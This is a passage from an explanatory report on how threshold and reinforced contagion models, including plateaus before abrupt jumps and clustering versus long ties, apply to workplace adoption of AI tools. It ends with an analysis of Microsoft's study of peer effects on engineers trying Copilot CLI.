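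*The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an experiment with two thin superconducting layers that affected each other through heat. After the researchers moved the current slightly past its critical value, the electrical resistance stayed nearly level for up to thousands of seconds and then dropped to zero. At the critical point, on average, each segment that changed state led to one change in the other layer.

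The mechanism found in layers of metal also operates in Watts's threshold model, which is closer to how people choose software. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*, simulated the model on a network of 5.12 million people with about 7.5 ties each, where everyone had a threshold of 16%. These values put the network at the edge of the range in which a single adopter can start a cascade. For a long time, each new adopter converted about one other person, but also left many people needing only one more adopting contact to reach their thresholds.

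These nearly convinced people made little difference at first because the chain of adoption seldom reached them again. Eventually, new adopters began to reach people whom earlier adopters had already brought close to their thresholds. Each adoption then triggered more than one other, and the rest of the cascade followed quickly.

Lee and colleagues found that the length of the plateau grows with the cube root of the population size, so it lasts ten times as long with a thousand times as many people. They called it a golden time for stopping an epidemic because few people have caught the disease yet. If a company wanted its staff to use a tool, the launch would look like a failure during this period.

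The plateau depends on influence reaching distant parts of the network. In *Distinct routes to phase transitions in spatial activation systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a million nodes on a square grid, with an average of ten ties each. Each node adopted once six of its contacts had adopted. They varied the typical length of a tie and measured the largest connected cluster of adopters as the randomly chosen set of initial adopters grew.

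When typical ties were three to five grid steps long, the critical transition was continuous, because adoption grew in local patches that rarely joined into a cascade. At six to 12 steps, the transition was abrupt but had no square-root scaling. One cluster of adopters grew past a critical size and then expanded outwards. The researchers found a mixed-order transition, with a long plateau followed by a sudden avalanche, only when ties could span the whole grid.

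*The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, by Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for the missing square root. They studied failures spreading across a grid rather than adoption. When each node depended on another fairly close by, the decisive damage built up in an area too small to affect the total. When nodes could depend on others anywhere, damage built up everywhere at once, so the total began to curve before it collapsed.

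This evidence counts against the broadest claims for the plateau mechanism. In Complexity Science Hub's *When Systems Suddenly Tip* (2025), Havlin said he believed the mechanism explains most, if not all, abrupt transitions in nature and even in real life. But Havlin also helped develop the failure model, in which an expanding hole completes many of the abrupt collapses. An AI tool that passed only between neighbouring teams might spread the same way, as a front moving through the company.

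### A jump without local thresholds

In every adoption model so far in this section, people wait until enough others have adopted. The 2025 model by Xue and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, produces a mixed-order jump without that rule.

People in their model start as non-adopters. An adopter can persuade each non-adopting contact, and each attempt has its own independent chance of success. Adopters later lose interest and stop persuading others, but they still count towards the tool's popularity. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

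*β* + *αR*/*N*,

up to a maximum of one. Here *β* is the tool's intrinsic attractiveness, *R* is the number of people who have adopted and since lost interest, *N* is the population and *α* is the strength of macro-level reinforcement. If *α* is 0.5 and *R* has reached 20% of the population, popularity adds ten percentage points to the chance that each attempt succeeds. In the simulations, one randomly chosen person adopted first, and every adopter had a single round in which to persuade contacts.

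A tool spreads widely only if its attractiveness, *β*, reaches a critical value, β_c. Changing *α* does not affect this value, because a new tool has no popularity yet. Xue and colleagues estimated β_c from the network alone, using how fast the number of paths through it grows with path length, excluding paths that immediately double back. The faster that number grows, the less attractive a tool needs to be to spread widely.

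If α is below the reinforcement threshold α_c, final adoption rises smoothly from zero as β passes β_c. If α is above α_c, final adoption jumps at β_c, and the jump is accompanied by critical scaling.

As more people adopt, popularity makes the remaining people easier to persuade, but there are fewer of them. Adoption can jump only if the first effect outweighs the second. Xue and colleagues also argue that many people must have similar chances of adopting, so that they adopt at about the same time.

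A jump is less likely in a network with strong localization, where spread concentrates in a small, well-connected core. The core adopts early, and the people outside it have fewer ties through which to pass the tool on. To measure localization, Xue and colleagues scored how central each person is, then divided the standard deviation of the scores by the average score and by the average number of ties. In artificial networks, *α*_c was about 2.63 times this measure. The formula's predictions also agreed closely with simulations on 74 real-world networks. No study appears to have measured *α* for an AI tool.

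The researchers also rewired one real network without changing anyone's number of ties. The original had a few highly central people, and the rewiring spread centrality more evenly. This raised β_c, the attractiveness the tool needed to spread at all, from 0.104 to 0.183, and lowered α_c, the reinforcement needed for a jump, from 1.17 to 0.58.

Xue and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off in random networks. If *k* is the average number of ties and *L* is localization, then

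β_c = 1/(*k*³*L*² + *k* − 1).

Suppose two such networks each average ten ties per person. In the more even one, the number of ties has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so β_c is 10% and α_c is about 0.08. In the uneven one, a few people have very many ties and the standard deviation is 20, so β_c is only 2% but α_c is about 0.53. A tool with a 3% chance of success per attempt would die out in the even network and spread in the uneven one. With a much more attractive tool and an *α* of 0.2, adoption would jump at the critical point in the even network but not in the uneven one.

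Adding ties lowers both critical values, β_c and α_c, so the trade-off applies only when the average number of ties stays the same. Xue and colleagues suggest that, in that case, highly attractive products do better in networks with low localization, where adoption can go further, while less attractive products do better in highly localized networks, where they can at least get started. Many of the 74 networks had low values of both β_c and α_c. Collaboration networks were the main exceptions, which may matter for tools that spread between colleagues.

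Under this model's local rule, nobody needs a second adopting contact, and at any given level of popularity the spread is a simple contagion. So even a perfect mixed-order jump in the adoption of an AI service would not show that people wait for several of their contacts to adopt. The jump might come from general popularity instead. *A universal route to explosive phenomena* describes a wider pattern in which researchers have made continuous transitions discontinuous by adding many different features to standard models. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who have different numbers of adopting contacts at the same moment, when the tool is equally popular for all of them.

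The type of jump also depends on how the model treats people who stop using a product. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) changes the model so that these people become non-adopters again and may later return. Only current adopters count towards popularity. Strong reinforcement still produced a jump, but it was first-order rather than mixed-order. This version is probably closer to AI subscriptions, which people can cancel. The original model suits cases where popularity accumulates, such as a published count of everyone who has ever signed up.

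### What weakens or removes the jump

Several 2026 studies examine jumps that come from groups rather than from separate ties. In these models, several adopters in a group are more persuasive together than they would be one at a time, and people who adopt can later stop. As a result, the jump comes with a range of conditions in which either low or high adoption can sustain itself.

*Adaptive behaviors neutralize bistable explosive transitions in higher-order contagion* (Mancastroppa, Karsai and Barrat, 2026) examines what happens when people become more careful as a disease spreads around them. The authors simulated the disease on several records of face-to-face contact, including one from a hospital. The main simulations used strong group effects, with two infected members making a group 16 times as infectious as one did.

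When people were not cautious, infection jumped. When they based their caution on how many of their contacts were infected, the jump was smaller and occurred under a narrower range of conditions. When they based it on how many of their groups had more than 30% of the other members infected, the transition became continuous. The group effect needs several people in the same group to be infected at once, and caution made that rarer. When the disease passed only between pairs, the transition was continuous with or without caution.

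The equivalent for AI would be workers who become more wary of a tool as they see more colleagues using it, perhaps because they notice its mistakes or fear for their jobs. Such wariness could turn a jump into gradual growth even if most people still responded well to group encouragement. This is only an analogy, because avoiding a disease and resisting a new tool are different decisions.

How groups overlap also affects whether adoption jumps. In *Nesting Controls Phase Transitions in Higher-Order Contagion*, Maia, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2026) measured how far smaller groups sit inside larger ones. A team of four contains six possible pairs. If four of those pairs also interact on their own, the team's nesting coefficient for pairs is 4/6, or about 0.67.

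In simulations of 10,000 nodes and about 56,000 groups, high nesting let contagion start more easily but made the transition smooth. Low nesting delayed the start and favoured a jump. In this model, a group can convert a member only when all the others have adopted. If the members also meet in pairs, adoption can spread through the group from a single adopter. If they do not, all but one must first adopt through contacts elsewhere. Few groups reach that point while adoption is low, but many reach it at about the same time once adoption is high enough.

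Nesting would be high, for example, in a project team whose members also work in pairs, and low in a committee whose members otherwise never meet. Maia and colleagues also analysed networks from face-to-face, online and biological data. Most were more nested than random regrouping would produce, and the more nested ones had smaller ranges in which both low and high adoption could persist. This suggests that ordinary working groups may be better at starting adoption than at making it jump.

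*Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that jumps are common. It models people who move between groups. When all groups were similar in size, faster movement could turn a continuous transition into a jump. But with group sizes and rates of movement measured in real social systems, a jump required extremely strong reinforcement. Wan and colleagues noted that studies of peer influence rarely find that reinforcement more than doubles the chance of adoption, so group influence alone may seldom be strong enough to cause a jump.

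Very unequal numbers of ties can also remove a jump. The unravelling group of holdouts in the four-tie network is an example of *k*-core percolation. Cho and Kahng note that this process has a mixed-order transition, which includes a jump, in ordinary random networks, but a continuous transition in some networks where a few members have enormous numbers of ties.

### Why real populations blur the jump

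The calculations for the four-tie network assume an unlimited population. In a finite one, chance affects who is in the seed and who is tied to whom, so a seed that succeeds in one population may fail in another of the same size. *Noise sensitivity in bootstrap percolation* (2015) describes a theorem by Balogh and Pittel that covers this network. Under this theorem, the range of seed sizes over which the outcome is uncertain shrinks at least as fast as one divided by the square root of the population. In a population 100 times larger, the range is about ten times narrower.

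Ishikawa and Fontanari found the same rule for the crowd with the four-tie equation, where each person's threshold is random. Their formulas imply that the critical seed would average about 11% across crowds of 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 percentage points. For crowds of 100,000, the standard deviation would be roughly 0.13 points. These values are rough because finite crowds approach the theoretical result very slowly. Halving the gap takes about 64 times as many people.

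Suppose a researcher collected results from many companies of 1,000 employees that all followed this model. Average final adoption would rise smoothly with the size of the pilot team, but the individual companies would fall into two clusters, one where adoption stalled at about a quarter of employees or fewer and one where everyone adopted. The jump would not be visible in the average, so the researcher would learn more from the full spread of results.

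The square-root scaling is even harder to see than the jump. According to Ishikawa and Fontanari, crowds near the critical point typically stall some distance from the theoretical 25%, and this gap shrinks only with the fourth root of the population, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many people. Few employers are large enough to show clear square-root scaling, even if the model described their staff perfectly.

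Spontaneous adopters, like those in Ruan and colleagues' model, also blur the jump. They add to the seed, so even a 10% seed in the four-tie network would eventually pass the critical point. The size of the pilot team would then mainly affect how long wide adoption took. The jump would remain only as a sudden acceleration after a slow period.

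## Does reinforced adoption spread better through close-knit groups or long ties?

Most of the calculations so far used random networks, where a person's contacts rarely know each other, though in workplaces they often do because people work in teams. Researchers disagree about whether this clustering helps or hinders the spread of behaviours that people are more likely to adopt after seeing several others adopt them.

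Long ties clearly help news and diseases spread. Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances carry information further than close friends, because close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same things. Centola and Macy asked whether this still holds when one adopting contact isn't enough to persuade someone to adopt.

### Why long ties can fail

Centola and Macy began with a ring in which each person has ties to the two nearest people on either side. Suppose the ring has 1,000 people, everyone needs two adopting contacts, and persons 1 and 2 have adopted. Person 3 has ties to both, so person 3 adopts. Person 4 then has two adopting contacts, persons 2 and 3, and adopts next, and so on. The same happens in the other direction, so two people adopt each round and everyone has adopted after 499 rounds.

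If a long tie between persons 3 and 500 replaces the tie between persons 1 and 3, persons 3 and 4 each have only one adopting contact, so adoption stops there. It can still spread around the ring in the other direction, but a second break on that side would stop it there too. The long tie doesn't make up for this, because one adopting contact on the far side of the ring is too few to persuade person 500.

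Adoption needs a wide bridge to jump across the ring, meaning several ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Two ties must lead from adopters to one distant person, and a third must lead from an adopter to one of that person's neighbours, who then also has two adopting contacts. In general, a threshold of *a* contacts requires a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties. Centola and Macy note that three randomly placed ties almost never form such a bridge, while removing three ties is very likely to break the ring.

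Networks with more ties per person can lose some local ties without stopping adoption. If everyone on the ring has ten ties, the widest bridge between overlapping neighbourhoods has 15 ties, and a threshold of two requires only three of them. Turning some of the spare ties into long ties then speeds up adoption. Centola and Macy found a similar pattern on a grid of 40,000 people with eight ties each and a threshold of two. Some rewiring sped up adoption, but more slowed it down, and cascades almost always failed once roughly 10% of the ties were random.

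### Centola's online experiment

Centola (2010) tested the argument on real people in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" they couldn't contact. Participants could join an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment knew about, and whenever someone joined, the study emailed an invitation to that person's buddies.

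Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies with each other. In the random networks, everyone had the same number of buddies, but Centola had rewired the ties to remove the overlap. He ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each, with 98 to 144 people per network and six or eight buddies per person. Each network started with one adopter.

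Adoption spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, where an average of 54% of people joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation had a smaller effect, and later ones had no significant effect, perhaps because few people received that many.

Members with more buddies in the forum were also more likely to return to it. The news service HealthDay reported that 15% of members with one buddy there returned, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between networks, because Centola did not randomly assign how many of a person's buddies joined.

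The experiment is strong evidence that clustering can help a reinforced behaviour spread. But it also shows that people don't follow a strict threshold of two. If everyone had needed two contacts to adopt first, adoption in both kinds of network would have stopped at one person.

### When one contact is sometimes enough

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) examined how contagions spread when people sometimes adopt below the threshold. In their main model, which they call a noisy threshold, a person with two adopting contacts always adopts, but a person with only one also has a small chance *q* of adopting in each round.

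They compared the ring of *n* people with a rewired version in which everyone keeps a tie to the person on either side and random long ties replace the other two, for an average of four ties each. Under a strict threshold of two, adoption never reaches everyone in the rewired network. With noise, it reaches everyone within about 4√*n*/*q* rounds, ignoring a factor that grows extremely slowly with *n*. The original ring takes at least about *n*/4 rounds, however large *q* is.

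If the population becomes 100 times larger and *q* stays the same, adoption takes about 100 times as long to spread through the ring, while the limit on the time for the rewired network rises only about tenfold. In a large population, adoption therefore spreads faster with long ties, provided *q* is well above 1/√*n*.

Long ties in the rewired network can supply reinforcement once there are enough adopters for two of their long ties to reach the same person. Adoption begins slowly, as people with one adopting neighbour occasionally adopt and a stretch of adopters grows along the ring. A stretch of *L* adopters has about 2*L* long ties, and the expected number of distant people who receive two of them is about 2*L*²/*n*. This number reaches one when *L* is √(*n*/2), or about 22 people in a population of 1,000 and 707 in a population of a million. Someone far away then has two adopting contacts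 and adopts, which starts a new stretch there.

Higher thresholds require more noise. For a threshold of *θ* contacts, the theorem requires *q* well above *n* to the power of −1/*θ*. In a population of a million, that quantity is 0.1% for a threshold of two, 1% for three and about 3% for four. These figures are orders of magnitude, not exact cut-offs.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Eckles and colleagues also simulated networks of 1,000 people. Adoption spread faster in the rewired network once the chance of adopting below the threshold exceeded 0.74% per round. People get a new chance in every round, so someone with one adopting contact would have about a 52% chance of adopting within 100 rounds, while a strict threshold process takes about 500 rounds to spread around the ring. Whether 0.74% counts as rare depends on how long a round is. At 0.74% a day, about one in five people with a single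 adopting contact would take up an AI tool within a month.

Real networks are less regular than rings, so Eckles and colleagues also simulated adoption on friendship, advice and household networks from villages in China, India and Uganda, and on Facebook networks from 40 American colleges. People with at least two adopting contacts always adopted, while those with one had a 5% chance of adopting each round. In all five datasets, replacing 10% of the ties with random ones reduced the average time for adoption to reach 90% of people. Adding random ties also sped up adoption more than adding ties between people who already shared a contact. In the Chinese villages, increasing the number of ties by 10% at random had a larger effect than increasing it by 25% with ties between people who shared a contact. The direction of the results was the same when people with one adopting contact had only a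 0.1% chance of adopting each round.

Centola and Macy had also tried thresholds with some randomness and found that rewiring still hindered adoption. But people in their test kept reconsidering, so someone who adopted after seeing one adopter would probably drop out again before a second contact joined. Eckles and colleagues agree that long ties lose their advantage in that case. Their theorem allows people to give up a behaviour only rarely, so it may fit a tool that a team builds into its daily work better than one that people try for an afternoon.

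### Reach against reinforcement

In Eckles and colleagues' model, adopters normally keep influencing their contacts forever, so almost everyone eventually adopts and the main question is how quickly. Wan and colleagues let adopters lose their influence after a set number of rounds, so adoption can also die out. As in the example in the first section, each adopting contact has a chance *p*₁ of persuading someone before the threshold is reached and a higher chance *p*₂ once it is reached.

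Wan and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. Suppose everyone has six ties, the threshold is three, and three connected people adopt at the start. In a large random network, they have ties to 14 other people, each of whom is tied to only one adopter. On a ring, three adjacent adopters have ties to only six other people, but two of those people are tied to all three adopters, two are tied to two adopters, and two are tied to one. The table shows how many people would adopt on average in the next round.

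| Chance per contact before the threshold (*p*₁) | Chance from the threshold onwards (*p*₂) | New adopters, random network | New adopters, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

With the values from the first section, 20% and 80%, the random network's wider reach almost exactly offsets the ring's stronger reinforcement. Weaker reinforcement favours the random network. The ring has a clear advantage only when a single contact rarely persuades anyone but three usually do.

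In a random network, adopters' contacts rarely overlap, so continued spread depends almost entirely on *p*₁. As in Watts's cascade condition, each adopter must convert at least one more person on average. If adopters have *k* ties and stay influential for *T* rounds, *p*₁ must be at least

1 − (1 − 1/(*k* − 1))^(1/*T*).

| Ties per person | Influential for 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
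| 4 | 33% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 11% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

If everyone in a random network has ten ties, and each adopter has a 3% chance per round of getting a given contact to adopt a tool, the tool would die out if adopters mentioned it only once. It would spread if they kept using it visibly for five rounds.

Wan and colleagues simulated the full range of combinations in which *p*₂ was at least as high as *p*₁. Adoption spread further on the ring for some combinations and further in the random network for others. For a third group, it reached most people in both networks but did so faster in the random one, and for the rest it spread little in either. The ring did best when people had ten ties, the threshold was two and adopters were influential for one round. Even then, adoption reached at least 5% more of the population on the ring than in the random network in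 only 22% of the combinations.

The 22% figure counts every combination of *p*₁ and *p*₂ equally, whereas real behaviours are probably concentrated in some parts of the range, so it isn't the probability that clustering would help a particular product. The size of the reinforcement is more informative. In these simulations, the ring gained its 5% advantage only when *p*₂ was at least about 1.9 times *p*₁.

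Eckles and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on mobile-data coupons that comes close to this level of reinforcement. People who received a coupon from two contacts were 2.28 to 2.90 times as likely to adopt as people who received it from one. Two contacts acting independently would almost double a small chance of adoption. If adoption was rare, as it usually is with coupons, the second contact was therefore about 1.3 to 1.9 times as persuasive as the first. That reinforcement is barely enough for adoption to spread better through close-knit groups than through long ties, even under favourable conditions.

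### What remains of the case for clustering

The two sides' main results are compatible. If nobody ever adopts after seeing only one adopter, long ties can't replace the overlapping ties that carry adoption from group to group. Wan and colleagues found that, in this case, adoption always spreads better through clustered networks if adopters stay influential. Clustered networks can also spread adoption better when a single contact has some effect, provided that reinforcement is strong and adopters influence others only briefly.

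Centola's experiment probably met these conditions. People had few buddies, and each adopter sent each buddy only one email, which other messages could soon bury. His clustered networks also had a grid-like structure, where adoption can spread around people who refuse. When Wan and colleagues simulated the experiment, adoption spread better through the clustered networks for some values of *p*₁ and *p*₂, as it had in the real experiment. This happened in fewer cases when influence lasted longer or people had more buddies.

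The 0.74% figure from the ring of 1,000 people isn't universal either. Wan and colleagues repeated Centola and Macy's test of random thresholds, with eight ties per person and permanent adoption. Heavy rewiring slowed adoption when a person with one adopting contact had about a 2% chance of adopting per round, and sped it up when the chance was about 12%. Reinforced adoption spreads faster on a ring with eight ties per person than on one with four, so adoption through a single contact has to be more likely before long ties speed up the spread.

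Much of the disagreement also disappears if long ties are added to existing ties rather than replacing them. Eckles and colleagues proved that adding random ties to an intact ring speeds up adoption even under a strict threshold of two. The time to spread through *n* people then grows roughly as *n* to the power of 2/3 instead of in proportion to *n*. For a company, introducing engineers to colleagues in other departments is therefore safer than breaking up their teams. But added ties can slow adoption when the threshold is a share of a person's contacts, because a new contact who hasn't adopted lowers that share.

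Centola and Macy's emphasis on wide bridges also remains valid. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that these bridges can span long distances, for example when large groups of people on social media have many contacts in common. Two offices on different continents could have a wide bridge between them if many of their engineers worked on the same projects.

### What to measure for an AI tool

To place an AI tool on this map, a researcher would first need to know how often people adopt it when none of their contacts has, which is the baseline, and how often they adopt it when one has. If 2% of people with no adopting contacts start using a tool each month, compared with 3% of those with one, that contact accounts for at most one percentage point. The researcher would then look at people with two or more adopting contacts to see how much reinforcement adds. This requires data like the exposure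 records of Microsoft's engineers, discussed in the next section.

The researcher would also need to know how long adopters stay influential. An engineer whose coding agent contributes to every code review may influence colleagues for months, while someone who uses a chatbot privately may mention it once. The researcher would then need to count each person's contacts, including only those whose use of the tool the person would notice. An engineer might exchange messages with 100 colleagues but see how only eight of them work. Even with these numbers, the comparison between rings and random networks would be rough, because it gives everyone the same number of ties, which leaves out networks where spread concentrates in a well-connected core.

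An average adoption rate can also hide differences between people. Suppose 5% of people with one adopting contact take up a tool within a month. Everyone may have had a 5% chance and will have another next month, or 5% of people may need only one adopting contact while the other 95% will always need more. The theorem about long ties relies on the first explanation. Eckles and colleagues allowed thresholds to vary, but they still gave everyone the same chance of adopting below their threshold. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow people who continue to have exactly one adopting contact. If new adoptions among them soon stop, fixed differences between people are the more likely explanation.

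### Boundaries that block and boundaries that delay

This difference determines how long a stall lasts. In the team of six from the second section, each member has one outside contact. Under a strict threshold of 18%, nobody on the team ever adopts, even after all their outside contacts have.

Now suppose each member has a 1% chance per week of adopting anyway. The chance that at least one of the six does so in a given week is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, so the average wait is about 17 weeks. The rest of the team then follows, so the boundary delays adoption by about four months instead of blocking it forever. If the weekly chance were 0.1%, the average delay would be more than three years, which for most practical purposes would still be a block.

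If the threshold rises to 40%, each member needs three of their six contacts to have adopted, so two people must adopt below their threshold before the rest follow. If each member has a 1% chance per week of doing so, this takes about 37 weeks on average, provided nobody gives up. But if the first adopter has a 10% chance per week of abandoning the tool, the chance that a second joins before the first quits is only about one in three. Poor retention can therefore nearly block adoption that would otherwise only be delayed.

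Early adoptions that bypass the threshold can also set off growth that looks sudden. *Competition between simple and complex contagion on temporal networks* (Andres, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,000 people who repeatedly met random groups of five others. Most decisions required two adopters in the group, but in 5% of decisions each adopter had an independent chance of persuading the person. When that chance was high, the threshold cascade began earlier because these few adoptions supplied the adopters it needed. Total adoption grew slowly at first and then surged.

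It is hard to tell from one stalled team which kind of boundary it has. Even if each person has a 1% chance of adopting each week, there is a 46% chance that nobody on the team of six has adopted after 13 weeks. A company with 100 such teams could tell much sooner, because it would expect about six teams to start adopting in the first week if the chance were 1%, about one every two weeks if it were 0.1%, and none under a strict threshold.

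## Do workers take up AI tools because their colleagues do?

Microsoft has unusually good records for answering this question, covering which of its engineers had access to an AI agent, whom they worked with and when each first used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used them to study Copilot CLI, a coding agent that engineers run by typing commands in a terminal. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes the agent.

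The sample consisted of software engineers who could use Copilot CLI from 5 January 2026 but hadn't used it before. The researchers left out anyone who had held a licence for the rival Claude Code, and two large divisions with broad access to it, because people who already have one agent face a different choice. They followed the remaining engineers until 29 April.

The researchers estimated the chance that an engineer who had not yet tried the tool would open it in a given week, and how this chance varied with colleagues' use of the tool. They adjusted for the week, the engineer's broad division, seniority, years at the company, earlier coding activity and earlier use of Copilot in code editors.

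An engineer's reviewer peers are the people they had exchanged at least three code reviews with in the 13 weeks before the rollout. Skip-level peers are everyone who reports up to the same manager's manager. The researchers also recorded whether the engineer's direct manager used the tool. A colleague counted as a user only if they had used the tool in the previous 14 days, so someone who tried it and gave up stopped counting after two weeks.

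| Colleagues who had recently used the tool | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of reviewer peers | +54% | A similar rise |
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager | +82% | +22% |

The baseline in each row is engineers who had no recent users in that group. Use among skip-level peers predicted whether engineers tried a tool more strongly than anything else the researchers measured.

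### What the odds mean

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of engineers with no exposure try the tool in a given week, their odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Increasing those odds by 216% multiplies them by 3.16, giving 0.0645, which corresponds to a chance of 0.0645/1.0645, or 6.1%. By the same method, the increase for reviewer peers raises the chance from 2% to 3.0%, and the increase for managers raises it to 3.6%.

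These differences add up over time. If 2% of the engineers who haven't yet tried the tool do so each week, 28% of them will have tried it after 16 weeks, compared with 63% at a weekly rate of 6.1%.

When an event is common, its probability rises by a noticeably smaller proportion than its odds. If 40% of engineers normally keep using the tool after trying it, a 66% increase in the odds raises that share to 52.5%. In this example, having many skip-level peers who use the tool triples the chance of trying it in a given week but raises the chance of continuing by only about a third. However, the first increase is four percentage points and the second is more than 12, so the table alone doesn't show that colleagues matter less for retention.

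An engineer may also be exposed through all three routes. The model assumes that the three odds ratios multiply, giving 1.54 × 3.16 × 1.82, or almost nine times the original odds. This would raise a 2% weekly chance to 15%. The researchers did not report testing whether having several kinds of adopting colleague is more persuasive than the separate associations imply.

### Is there a threshold in these figures?

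Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that an engineer's odds of adopting the tool rise as more of their reviewer peers use it. If every engineer waited until a quarter of those peers used it, the odds would stay flat below 25% and then jump. The finding therefore counts against one sharp threshold for everybody, but it is compatible with thresholds that vary, because each increase in exposure would then lead a few more people to adopt the tool.

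The data are too coarse to show much more about the shape of the rise. The researchers sorted engineers into four bands, in which 0%, 1–10%, 10–25% or at least 25% of their peers used the tool. The top band combines engineers with a quarter of their peers using the tool and those with all of them using it, so the data can't show whether additional adopters have less and less effect above a quarter.

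The bands also don't show how many colleagues have adopted. An engineer with four reviewer peers needs only one user among them to reach the top band, while an engineer with 40 needs ten. Nobody with fewer than ten reviewer peers can be in the 1–10% band. Comparing the bands therefore partly means comparing engineers who review code with many people to those who review it with few.

Simple contagion could also produce the result for reviewer peers. Suppose an engineer has 20 reviewer peers and a 2% chance per week of trying the tool without any encouragement. If each peer who adopts adds an independent 0.2% chance, five adopters raise the weekly chance to 1 − (0.98 × 0.998⁵), or 3.0%. This matches the figure calculated above from the 54% increase in odds.

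Some of the engineers with no exposure must have tried the tool, since otherwise the researchers could not have calculated a percentage increase over their odds. This rules out a strict threshold under which nobody adopts until some share of their reviewer peers has, and likewise for skip-level peers. It doesn't rule out a threshold that counts all of a person's contacts, because an engineer whose reviewers ignored the tool may have had a friend elsewhere in the company who used it.

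People also hear about tools from sources other than their contacts. *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* (Henley, 2026), which connects the Microsoft results to Granovetter's model, gives the example of a newsletter about programming tools that Google posts in its toilets. Researchers found that the newsletter got developers to try new tools. Such sources lead some people to adopt a tool before the number of their contacts using it reaches their threshold, and these adoptions allow long ties to spread a behaviour that usually needs reinforcement from several contacts.

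### Similar people and shared instructions

The associations could also arise without any influence. In a hypothetical company, no engineer pays attention to what colleagues use. In half of the departments, the work suits a coding agent, and each week 6% of the engineers who haven't tried it do. In the other half, only 2% do. After five weeks, about 27% of engineers in the first group of departments have tried the agent, compared with about 10% in the second.

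If they all kept using it, a researcher who looked at the sixth week would find that engineers' odds of trying the agent were 213% higher when more than a quarter of their colleagues used it. That is almost exactly the figure for skip-level peers at Microsoft.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to have ties to each other. Their adjustments help with some versions of the problem. For example, engineers who merge a lot of code may work together and also be keen on coding agents, but the researchers compared people with similar levels of earlier activity. However, they had no measure of whether a department's code is easy for an agent to work on.

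Instructions are another possible common cause. A senior manager might tell 60 engineers to try the tool, and some would do so that week and others two weeks later. The early users would then appear to have influenced the late ones, even though everyone was following the same instruction. Measuring colleagues' use before the engineer's first use doesn't solve this. Adjusting for week and division doesn't either, because those adjustments account for company-wide events and lasting differences between divisions, but not for an instruction given to one department in March.

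Survey evidence suggests that employers' instructions could matter a good deal. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Some of this association may run the other way, since frequent users have more reason to notice the strategy. But if a clear strategy does raise use, it does so for many colleagues at once.

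The size of the skip-level association also suggests common causes. Engineers see their reviewer peers' work directly, but their skip-level peers may include dozens of people whose work they never see. If people adopted mainly because they watched colleagues succeed, we would expect the association to be stronger for reviewer peers. Skip-level peers share a senior manager, a budget and often a type of work, so their behaviour is a good indicator of conditions in the department.

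There are other explanations for the gap. A share based on five people varies more by chance than one based on 60, and that variation tends to weaken an association. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) suggests that engineers treat widespread use as a sign of what the organisation values. That would be a real social influence, but it would come from a department's general mood rather than from particular contacts.

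Colleagues' influence could also be unpleasant. Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, told LeadDev that some people adopt because everyone around them seems excited, and others because they fear looking foolish or angering their boss. Adoption figures look the same in both cases, at least in the short term.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Shared surroundings can't fully explain who takes up AI tools, because close colleagues often differ widely in how much they use them. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company for *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025). The two developers in each pair shared a manager, job title, seniority, country and main programming language, and both had free access to GitHub Copilot. Over about eight weeks, the typical frequent user used Copilot on 33 days and the typical infrequent user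 on 5.5.

The researchers chose pairs with large differences in use, so the study cannot show how common such differences are. It does show that a developer can share a team with an enthusiastic user and still rarely use the tool. Frequent users tended to treat it as a collaborator and to experiment when it failed, while infrequent users more often saw it as a feature and gave up quickly. Colleagues' demonstrations on the team's own tasks still changed some developers' minds about whether the tool was useful.

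Other Microsoft researchers have written about peer influence in *Harvard Business Review*. According to PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more*, 88% of employees in the top quarter for AI use described their local peers as highly influential, compared with 50% in the bottom quarter. This is weaker evidence than the engineers' records because people can misjudge what influenced them, and someone who already uses AI every day may seek out colleagues who do the same.

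Half of the people in the bottom quarter for AI use also said their peers were highly influential, and some of those peers may have discouraged them from using it. PEX Network also describes a 1,100-person division of a services company in which weekly users are concentrated in some parts of the network and light users in others. Colleagues influencing each other would produce this pattern, but so would similar people forming ties with each other.

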